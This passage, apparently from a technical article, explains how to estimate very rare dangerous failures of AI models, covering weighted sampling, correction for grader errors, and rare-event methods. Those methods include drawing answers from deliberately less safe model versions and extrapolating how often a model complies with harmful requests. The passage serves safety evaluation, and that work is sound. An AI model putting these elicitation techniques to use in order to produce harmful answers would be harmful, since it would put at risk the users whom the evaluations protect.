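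Favoring high-scoring posts too strongly can make the estimate less precise. With γ at 1, a post that scores 0.9 is nine times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular post that scores 0.1. With γ at 4, it is 6,561 times as likely. In the simulation, violating posts made up 20% of the sample with γ at 4, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. This is because violating posts with low scores were rarely sampled, and when one was, its very large weight dominated the estimate.

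Pinterest watches for this with the effective sample size, which here measures how much precision uneven weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σ *aᵢ*)² ÷ Σ *aᵢ*²

where *aᵢ* is the weight of item *i* in the final estimate. If all the weights are equal, the result is the number of labels. With γ at 4, the 10,000 labels had an effective size of only about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

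The simulation also tested the effect of a worsening risk score, which can happen when users start posting new kinds of content. Dobi and colleagues redrew the scores so that violating and harmless posts had more similar scores. A moderate decline widened the interval by 27% and a severe one by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth in both cases. This is because the weights correct for each post's known chance of selection, however poor the score is. Even the severely degraded score was better than none, since ignoring the score (γ = 0) made the interval about 85% wider than it was with the original score.

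During this decline, the violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but the effective sample size barely changed, so monitoring only the effective sample size would have missed the problem. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it also runs the old and new scores side by side to check that they give the same prevalence estimate.

A floor as small as the simulation's ε, one in a million, keeps the estimate unbiased but still allows huge weights. *Five nines* means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, the rate in the running example. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a test that learns which inputs make a language model fail and samples them more often, but also draws from the ordinary distribution to limit the weights. If half of all draws are ordinary, no result can count for more than twice what it would in a plain random sample.

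### From posts to AI answers

Pinterest's system measures posts made by people, and a popular post can reach millions of viewers, whereas a model's answer in a private conversation usually reaches one. Every conversation therefore has a *C* of 1, and only the risk score affects its chance of selection.

Pinterest scores posts that already exist, but before a release the new model hasn't answered anything, so the developer has to score the user's messages, perhaps together with the old model's answer. The new model then only needs to answer the 40,000 conversations in the sample. The estimate is still unbiased, but a score based on the old model's mistakes may be a poor guide to where the new one fails. The score would also be little help with a failure like the wrong painkiller dose, where the question looks ordinary and only the answer is dangerous. To find those failures efficiently, the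 developer would have to generate and score far more answers than it grades.

Pinterest's scoring models also had no part in making the posts they scored. But an AI developer's screen, like its tests, may share the assistant's blind spots if all three are based on the same guidelines. The more those blind spots overlap, the more failures end up in the unflagged group, where they are hardest to find.

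Finally, Pinterest's violations are much more common than the failures in the running example. In one policy area, Pinterest can detect a 5% week-to-week change with 10,000 labels a day, which by a rough calculation requires at least 800 violating posts in each day's sample. A plain random sample of 40,000 of the assistant's conversations contains 0.4 failures on average. Pinterest's results are good evidence that the weighting works, but they don't show how well it works when the sample contains almost no failures.

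### When one failure adds 495

With 20,000 labels in each of the assistant's two groups, the developer finds about 11 or 12 failures among the flagged conversations. At 5.2 each, they add up to about 60, which is correct for that group. The expected number of failures among the unflagged conversations is

20,000 × 40/9,895,550 ≈ 0.08

so only about 8% of samples contain one. When that happens, the single failure adds 495 to the estimate. The developer therefore usually gets an estimate of around 60, occasionally gets one of around 555, and rarely gets anything close to the true 100. The average is still right, because 0.08 × 495 is 40.

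Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, made fun of this kind of estimate. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, so they agree to give Sambo a 99% chance and each of the other 49 elephants a chance of 1 in 4,900. They draw Sambo, and the statistician estimates the herd's total weight as 100/99 of Sambo's weight. Had they drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Every possible estimate is absurd, even though the estimates average out to exactly the right total over many draws.

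One remedy is the Hájek estimator, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by the known size of the population. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2022) explains that this makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. With only one elephant in the sample, the sampling weight cancels out and the estimate becomes 50 times that elephant's weight, as the owner wanted. The estimator doesn't help the assistant's developer, because the sampling weights of the 40,000 conversations already add up to exactly 10 million, the size of the population. The developer's problem is that most samples contain no unflagged failures.

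A standard confidence interval would hide this problem. A sample with 12 flagged failures and no unflagged ones gives an estimate of 63, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 98, which excludes the true value. The usual formula calculates uncertainty from the failures in the sample, so a group where the developer found none adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty.

It is safer to apply the rule of three to the unflagged group separately. With 20,000 clean conversations, that group could still contain up to

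3/20,000 × 9,895,550 ≈ 1,480

failures a day. A plain random sample of 40,000 with no failures would have ruled out anything above 750. If the developer mainly wants an upper bound, spending half of the labels on flagged conversations has made the result worse.

### Choosing how to split the labels

The standard error is a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the true value across many samples. For a plain random sample of 40,000 conversations it is

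10,000,000 × √(0.00001/40,000) ≈ 158

failures a day. The equal split lowers it only slightly, to 142, and nearly all of that comes from the unflagged group.

Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern survey sampling, worked out the split that makes the standard error as small as possible. Each group, or stratum, should get labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the results inside it. For rare failures, that product is close to √(*N* × *F*), where *N* is the number of conversations in the group and *F* is the number of failures. In the example,

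flagged: √(104,450 × 60) ≈ 2,500

unflagged: √(9,895,550 × 40) ≈ 19,900

so about 89% of the labels should go to the unflagged conversations. The standard error is the sum of the two products divided by the square root of the number of labels:

(2,500 + 19,900)/√40,000 ≈ 112

The best sampling rate for each group is proportional to the square root of its risk. A flagged conversation is 142 times as likely to contain a failure as an unflagged one, so it should be about 12 times as likely to enter the sample. The equal split makes it 95 times as likely, which is too high.

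Even a standard error of 112 is larger than the 100 failures the developer is trying to count. Weighted sampling with the best split would still take about 1.25 million labels to bring it down to 20, half the 2.5 million that plain random sampling would take.

Oversampling also makes the sample less useful for other questions. If the developer used the equal split to estimate how often the assistant gets a date wrong, which has little to do with suicide risk, the 40,000 labels would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 20,400 random labels. Strief and Meeden demonstrate a similar problem in a simulated population. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works best when each unit's value is roughly proportional to its chance of selection. When they added the same constant to every value, which broke that proportionality, the average error rose from 4.6 to 9.0.

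### Splitting without knowing the answer

Neyman's formula requires the number of failures in each group, which is what the developer is trying to find out. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) calls the formula generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed model, because estimating the variation in each group would itself take many labels. Estimating that variation from a small trial sample could even be harmful. If the developer graded 5,000 unflagged conversations and found no failures, as would happen 98% of the time, the formula would assign that group no labels.

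A rough guess at how much a model's errors vary within each group can be good enough for deciding how to divide the labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried one in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, using ordinary test questions with checkable answers. They had a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times, then sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers varied in meaning. They used the consistency of those answers in each group in place of the unknown variation in the larger model's errors. They also added a constant to the formula so that groups where the small model's answers always had the same meaning still got a good share of the labels. In one set of tests, the average squared error was 83.7% of the error from plain random sampling, compared with 82.8% for a split based on the true variation.

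Across four sets of questions, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision, a modest saving. Errors on such questions are also far more common than 1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues also tried weighting each question individually instead of by group, but this did no better than random sampling. When the small model had high confidence on a question that was hard for the larger one, the question had a low chance of selection and therefore a very large weight.

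Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that dividing the data into groups first, then using the risk score to choose items within each group, can make individual weights safer. On a small breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, choosing by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did as well as random sampling would with 1.65 times as many labels. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, the combined method did as well as random sampling would with about nine times as many. On another set of digits, however, the score alone did better than the combined method.

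### The gain depends on what the screen misses

The assistant's 40,000 labels buy very different amounts of precision depending on how many of the 100 failures escape the screen. These figures use the best split in each case:

| Failures the screen misses | Labels for unflagged traffic | Standard error | Random labels for the same precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 89% | 112 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 65 | 236,000 |
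| 1 | 49% | 32 | 990,000 |

If the screen misses 40 failures, the labels are worth twice as many random ones. If it misses only one, they are worth about 25 times as many. In both cases the screen flags 104,450 conversations and catches 90% of crises, so the developer can't tell which row applies from the number of flags or the screen's sensitivity to crises. That depends on the screen's sensitivity to failures, which the developer can learn only by grading unflagged conversations.

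A developer who underestimates how many failures will escape flagging can end up with a much larger standard error than planned. If they expect one to escape, they will split the labels about equally between the flagged and unflagged groups and expect a standard error of 32. If 40 escape, it will be 142. A developer who expects 40 to escape will put 89% of the labels in the unflagged group. If only one escapes, their standard error will be 51, which is higher than the 32 an equal split would have given but much lower than they planned for.

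Reducing the screen's false alarms barely lowers the standard error. If the screen wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations instead of 1% and still caught the same 60 failures, the standard error for the best split would fall only from 112 to 109. Adding a second, looser screen can lower it much more. If the second screen flagged another 500,000 conversations and caught 35 of the 40 failures the first one missed, the standard error for the best split among the three groups would fall to 68. Almost all of those 500,000 conversations would be harmless, so the second screen would be useless for alerting staff, but it would still work for sampling because the developer grades only a small fraction of them.

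## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Sampling weights correct for how the developer picked conversations, but not for wrong labels. When failures are rare, even a grader that labels 99.9% of conversations correctly can make the estimated failure rate 100 times too high.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let *r* be the grader's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The grader flags a share *r* of the real failures and a share *f* of everything else, so

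measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the invented assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% (also invented numbers), and it grades a million conversations drawn at random. Ten of them contain a dangerous answer, and the grader catches nine. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. The measured rate is therefore about 1,009 in a million, roughly 101 times the true rate.

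Sensitivity hardly affects this result. A grader that caught only five of the ten failures would flag 1,005 conversations instead of 1,009, while one with half the false-positive rate would flag 509. Dobi and colleagues, who measure harmful posts at Pinterest, show that the relative error for rare violations is approximately

*f*/true rate − (1 − *r* + *f*)

Missed failures can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as failures become rarer. In their illustration, 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the false positive rate *f* is also 0.1%. Out of a million views, a grader with 90% sensitivity correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 999, so about half of its positives are false. The assistant's failures are 100 times rarer than the violating views in this example.

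For common failures, the same grader underestimates the rate instead. If the true rate were 5%, it would report about 4.6%, because its missed failures would outnumber its false alarms. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 1%.

### Subtracting the false positives

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the assistant it gives

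(0.001009 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

which is correct. But the developer is subtracting 1,000 from 1,009, so a small mistake in *f* ruins the answer. If the developer believed that *f* was 0.09%, the corrected estimate would be about 1,200 failures a day instead of 100. At 0.11%, it would be about minus 1,000.

Even knowing *f* exactly would not rescue a sample of a million. The number of false positives varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from one sample to the next, which is more than three times the number of real failures the grader catches. The developer can reduce this variation by having the grader read more conversations, but estimating *f* takes human labels. Suppose the developer will accept a margin of 1 in 100,000 either way, as large as the true rate itself. The estimate of *f* must then be within about 9 in a million, which requires

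0.001 × (1.96/0.000009)² ≈ 47 million

harmless conversations labeled by hand. A developer with that many labels from random traffic wouldn't need the grader. The labels would include about 470 real failures, enough to estimate the rate to within 9% by counting.

Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate as long as the false-positive rate, *f*, is less than about a tenth of it. For the assistant, *f* would have to be below one in a million.

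### Reading every flagged conversation

It is much cheaper to have experts read the 1,009 conversations that the grader flagged. If the experts make no mistakes, they discard the 1,000 false positives and confirm nine failures, and the developer no longer needs to know *f*. Nine failures in a million conversations correspond to 90 a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41 to 171.

This review cannot recover the tenth failure, which is among the 998,991 conversations that the grader did not flag. Dividing the number of confirmed failures by *r* corrects for such misses on average, but only if the developer knows *r*. Nine confirmed failures give an estimate of 100 failures a day if the grader's sensitivity is 90%, and 180 if it is 50%. Without a good estimate of *r*, the developer can only put a lower bound on the failure rate.

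If the experts, too, wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 harmless conversations, they would add ten false failures to the nine real ones. Pinterest's results suggest errors of this size are realistic. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. Those items were probably harder to judge than ordinary posts, but so are conversations a grader has flagged. A majority vote of three human reviewers lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 points and raised sensitivity by 3.3.

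### Validating the grader

The developer estimates *r* and *f* by comparing the grader's labels with experts' labels. Dobi and colleagues warn that validation cases chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates, because a grader may make more mistakes on risky or popular content. They sample validation cases the same way they sample cases for the measurement, and apply the same weights.

Suppose that hard negatives make up 1% of the assistant's traffic, and that the grader wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.05% of other harmless conversations. Its overall false-positive rate is

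0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

Half of the false positives therefore come from 1% of the traffic, so measuring the two groups separately shows where to improve the grader. If better instructions cut the error rate on hard negatives from 5% to 1%, *f* would fall to about 0.06%. But even with 10,000 labeled hard negatives, the standard error of their contribution to *f* would be 22 in a million, more than twice the failure rate, so subtracting *f* still wouldn't work.

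Estimating *r* requires real failures, and a million random conversations contain only ten. The developer can instead use an enriched validation set, where failures are more common than in traffic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a set, as long as the grader's error rates are the same there as in traffic. If the grader catches 180 of 200 dangerous answers, the margin on *r* is about four percentage points. But the error rates may well differ. If the 200 answers are more obviously dangerous than those in real traffic, the estimate of *r* will be too high, a problem called spectrum bias.

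The final confidence interval should reflect the uncertainty in *r* and *f* as well as in the measured rate. Lee and colleagues combine all three in the standard error

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *θ* the corrected rate, *n* the number of conversations graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of harmless and dangerous validation cases. The paper's full interval includes small adjustments for limited samples. Suppose the assistant's developer grades a million conversations and validates the grader on 100,000 harmless cases and 200 dangerous ones. Uncertainty in the measured rate contributes a standard error of 353 failures a day, uncertainty in *f* contributes 1,112, and uncertainty in *r* contributes 2. The combined standard error is about 1,170, so the interval runs from zero to roughly 2,400 failures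 a day.

Nearly all validation labels should therefore go to harmless cases. Minimizing the full formula gives about 10,500 harmless cases for every dangerous one. Lee and colleagues' shortcut for dividing the labels gives only about 99 to one here, because it assumes the measured rate is close to the true rate.

The measured rate also sets an upper limit on *f*, since false positives can't outnumber all flagged messages. The grader that Williams and colleagues used for calculator hacking flagged 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 messages. Apart from sampling error, its false-positive rate on that traffic can't be higher than this, which is about a third of the invented grader's rate. We can't tell from this limit how many of the flagged messages were real failures. If *f* were 20 in 100,000, for example, more than half of them would be false positives. Williams and colleagues describe their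 graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers should not measure a grader's errors on the same cases they used to choose it. A grader picked for doing well on 500 cases will usually do a little worse on the next 500.

### When the grader or the graded model changes

A small change in the grader can look like a large change in the assistant. If an update to the grader raised *f* from 0.1% to 0.12%, it would flag 2,000 more conversations a day, 20 times the number of real failures. Grader models can differ by much more than this. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, two recent models differed in sensitivity by 18 percentage points.

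Pinterest keeps the same version of its grader when it can, records the model and instructions used for each result, and checks every update against expert labels. Before accepting a sudden rise in the measured rate as real, it grades the same posts again and asks experts to review those that most affect the estimate. A developer who has to replace a grader could run the old and new versions on the same conversations to see how much of any change in the measured rate comes from the grader.

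A frozen grader's error rates can still change when it grades a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured each grader's quality by *r* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using one model's validation results for both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

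Suppose a new version of the assistant is no more dangerous than the old one but gives longer answers, which raise the grader's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. A developer who reused the old validation would conclude that the new version caused about 1,100 more failures a day. Developers therefore need to validate a grader separately for each model it grades, which removes much of the saving from automating the grading.

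### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the grader's average error without estimating *r* and *f*. The developer has the grader label a large sample, and has both the grader and experts label a smaller random one. The estimate is

share flagged in the large sample − (share flagged in the small sample − share of real failures in the small sample)

The part in parentheses measures how much the grader overstates the failure rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared the method with treating a model's predictions as correct. In every application it tried, the confidence intervals that ignored prediction errors missed the true value.

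A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. At 0 the developer ignores the grader, and at 1 the method is ordinary PPI. Both versions need a small hand-labeled sample that represents the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if failures are more common in that sample than in the traffic, so a developer cannot simply substitute an enriched test set.

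Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. Their simulations only covered true rates of 10% or more, but their formulas also apply to the assistant. The table shows the standard error, in failures a day, if experts label 100,000 random conversations and the grader labels an unlimited number:

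| Method | *f* = 1 in 1,000 | *f* = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,112 | 48 |
| PPI | 1,000 | 45 |
| PPI++ | 99.6 | 44 |

With the invented grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction and ordinary PPI are at least ten times less precise than ignoring the grader. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader a weight of less than 1%, but then gains almost nothing from it. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, all three methods more than halve the standard error. (These are only rough figures, because 100,000 random conversations contain just one failure on average.)

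For rare failures, the formulas imply that PPI++ can reduce the variance by at most about

sensitivity × precision

compared with the same number of expert labels alone. The invented grader's precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9%, so the reduction is about 0.8%. A grader with *f* of one in a million would have a precision of 90% and could reduce the variance by 81%.

Lee and colleagues also work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than spending the same expert labels on random conversations. When failures are rare, their condition is approximately

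*f* < *r*(2*r* − 1) × true rate

For a grader with 90% sensitivity, *f* would have to be below about 7 in a million, and the invented grader's *f* is about 140 times that. Feng and colleagues derive a similar condition for testing whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They designed their test to keep the risk of approving an unsafe model near a chosen level, such as 5%, even when the grader's error rates are uncertain. But one of their main simulations used a failure-rate limit of 25%, and they caution that their approximations may become less accurate when failures are rare.

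Another approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), uses the expert labels to calculate plausible ranges for *r* and *f*, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This introduces some bias but reduces random variation. The basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that groups cases by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

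The ranges can be too high when the grader's false-positive rate, *f*, is tiny. If the grader flagged none of 1,000 harmless cases, the default 75% equal-tailed range for *f* would run from about 0.013% to 0.21%. That range excludes a grader with a false-positive rate of one in a million, and even its lower end is 13 times the assistant's failure rate.

Letting a model choose which cases the experts label can also produce confidence intervals that miss the true rate too often. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, the methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 63–82% of the time. Intervals from random sampling, with or without PPI, contained it 92% of the time.

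Wu and colleagues suspect that the rarity of fraud was the main cause, and that cases the model confidently missed may have made the problem worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%, so the methods could easily leave them out of the sample. A sample without any of them can give an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Fraud was about 160 times as common as the assistant's dangerous answers. A random sample of 2.5% of the transactions contains 5.6 frauds on average, and the assistant's developer would need about 560,000 labels to expect as many dangerous answers.

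### When experts disagree

All of these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. They were judging answers to difficult conversations and would probably agree more often on ordinary traffic, but the difficult conversations matter most here.

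If each answer had a correct label and the clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, this level of agreement would mean each clinician was wrong in about 13–18% of cases. A majority vote of three would be wrong in 5–8%. But clinicians may also disagree because they have different views of good care. In that case, adding more votes gives a more stable estimate of the group's opinion but doesn't show which view is right.

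The "true rate" therefore depends on how the developer combines the experts' opinions. Suppose three clinicians read all 5,000 of the assistant's crisis conversations in a day. All three call the answer dangerous in 40 conversations, exactly two do so in another 60, and only one does so in another 200. (These numbers are invented as well.) The day's failures could then be any of the following:

| Rule | Failures a day | Overall rate |
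|---|---:|---:|
| All three clinicians agree | 40 | 1 in 250,000 |
| At least two agree | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average of the three clinicians' counts | about 147 | 1 in 68,000 |
| At least one calls it dangerous | 300 | 1 in 33,000 |

The running example's 100 failures a day are counted using the majority rule. A developer could reasonably choose a different rule. For example, when the possible harm is death, it could count any answer that even one clinician considers dangerous. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish the unanimous and single-vote counts alongside the main figure.

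The choice of voting rule also changes the grader's apparent accuracy. A grader that flagged exactly the 100 cases that a majority of experts flagged would have a sensitivity of 100% under the majority rule but only 33% under the single-vote rule. Under the unanimous rule, 60 of its 100 flags would be false positives. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the correct label as unknown and estimate it from the experts' conflicting judgments.

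## Estimating failures too rare for any sample to contain

All the methods so far count failures that turn up in a sample. If none turn up, the developer gets only an upper bound, which may be far above the true rate. To estimate the rate itself, the developer has to learn more from each test input than whether one answer passed. One way is to estimate the input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it will be a failure. This probability can be above zero even if the input has never produced a failure.

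If a model fails on an input once in 10,000 tries on average, a sample of 10,000 answers will contain no failures 37% of the time. Getting about ten failures would take 100,000 answers per input, or 31 million answers from each model for the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used.

Such inputs seem to be common, since Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests with one try, but to 74% at least once within 10,000 tries. With only a few tries per request, it looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but after about 1,000 tries the order reversed.

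### Drawing answers from a version that fails more often

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A developer can therefore calculate how likely a model is to write a particular answer, even if a different model wrote it.

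Importance sampling makes use of this. The developer takes a version of the model that fails more often, has it answer the same input *k* times, and grades the answers. The estimate is

elicitation probability ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *hᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *hᵢ* is 1 if answer *xᵢ* is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and *q*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the failure-prone version would. The fraction *p*/*q* is called the likelihood ratio. This works like weighted sampling of conversations, except that the developer samples from the possible answers to one input.

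Suppose the invented assistant's model answers a certain crisis message dangerously once in 10,000 tries. A failure-prone version does so 20% of the time, and each dangerous answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original. The developer draws 500 answers from the failure-prone version and finds about 100 dangerous ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000:

(1/500) × 100 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000

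The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to be as precise.

In practice, the savings are much smaller because the likelihood ratios vary from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get the same results, and they report that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

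The paper checked its estimates against 10,000 plain answers per request, which is only a rough test for failures this rare. A request that fails on average once in 10,000 tries will often show no failures in that many answers, and the comparison left out every request that showed none. A few of the estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 plain answers cannot confirm.

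### When the weights break down

The estimate is unbiased only if the failure-prone version can write every dangerous answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues build their versions to meet this condition. But the estimate can still be unreliable if the failure-prone version writes some of those answers too rarely.

Suppose the model gives two kinds of dangerous answers to the crisis message. In 4 of every 100,000 answers it states something harmful outright, and in 6 of every 100,000 it agrees that nothing can help. The failure-prone version gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only 3 times in 100,000. The weights are 1/5,000 for the first kind and 2 for the second.

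A sample of 500 answers will usually contain about 100 of the first kind and none of the second, which gives an estimate of 4 in 100,000, less than half the true value. About 1.5% of samples will contain an answer of the second kind, and their estimates will be 40 times too high. The developer will probably see the low estimate, which will look precise because it is based on 100 dangerous answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

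Long answers make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's mistakes either. In the first example, harmless answers have an average weight of 1.25, since the original model writes them slightly more often than the failure-prone version does. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer among the 500, the error adds an average of 1.25/500 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true probability. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 4% of 500-answer samples would contain such an error, and the average estimate would be double the true value.

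The developer also needs the probability of each answer under both versions, and Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals. Outsiders usually have neither for a commercial model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) object in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. This matters more for an agent that can delete files than for a chatbot whose test answers no user will read.

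### Other ways to reach rare answers

Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues' method relies on examples of the failure, which may be hard to find when the failure is very rare. Their own method doesn't need examples. They tested it on over 300 events in two small models, choosing events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. Some of these probabilities were as low as one in a billion. For one family of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the failure-prone version.

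The estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 answers from the smaller model, 95% of repeated runs had errors of no more than about 16-fold, on average, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That could be enough to distinguish a daily failure from one that happens once a decade. But these events were easier to define than a dangerous answer to someone in crisis, which has to be identified by a grader that can make mistakes.

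In the same study, Yang and colleagues tried a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) that explores possible texts through a series of small changes. The method found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works without a failure-prone version. The developer stops the original model partway through its answers, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, and drops some of the others. Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers look risky, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. The developer replaces them with 50 copies of the risky ones, which share their original weight of 0.02, and 50 of the others, which share the remaining 0.98. Each risky copy then has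 a weight of 0.0004. If five of these copies end in dangerous answers and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how badly the developer judges which answers look risky, although poor judgment makes it less precise. It also stays unbiased if the developer later changes the definition of a failure and regrades the same answers. A failure-prone version of the system built for the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure.

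In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate instead of weighting. They blend a model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model alone. If a blend with 60% of the original complied 10% of the time, one with 70% complied 1% of the time, and one with 80% complied 0.1% of the time, the trend would predict a compliance rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

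Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method was as good as plain sampling at predicting which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries, and it needed up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, although they used the less safe version of the model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues had found important. The test measured how well the method sorts requests into two groups, so it provides less evidence about how accurate the probabilities are. They also caution that the straight-line trend is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

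### Searching for rare inputs

These methods all start from a known input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied failures that are rare because few inputs trigger them, with the model always picking its most likely next token. They called the problem low probability estimation. Their targets were single tokens that very small models produced for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method they tested only 65,536 runs of the model.

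The researchers compared importance sampling of inputs with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the target token and weights them by how likely they were to occur. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores on random inputs and uses it to estimate how often the target would appear. The best version of activation extrapolation splits the activity for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns thousands of real examples into billions of synthetic ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

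Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to develop the second approach, because a search has to find an input that causes the failure, and that may be practically impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backward from an output to an input. A search for an input that produces one particular output would fail, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

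*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling of inputs often finds nothing for the rarest targets and gives an estimate of zero. The paper also shows that the best method depends on which errors cost more. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

A tenfold underestimate scores 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4, so the measure favors methods that err high. The paper's new method usually beats the older form of activation extrapolation on a more symmetrical measure, but the older method can do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer a method that errs high.

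Neither study used realistic conversations. Wu and Hilton built their inputs from independently chosen tokens, so they knew the exact probability of each input, but nobody knows the probability that a person in crisis will write a particular message. Wu and Hilton suggest that a separate language model could supply the inputs and their probabilities, but the estimate would then depend on how well that model imitates real users.

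### Extending a line from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues assume that a developer has a sample of realistic inputs and wants to know what will happen when the model receives far more of them. They first estimate each input's elicitation probability *p* and convert it to a score:

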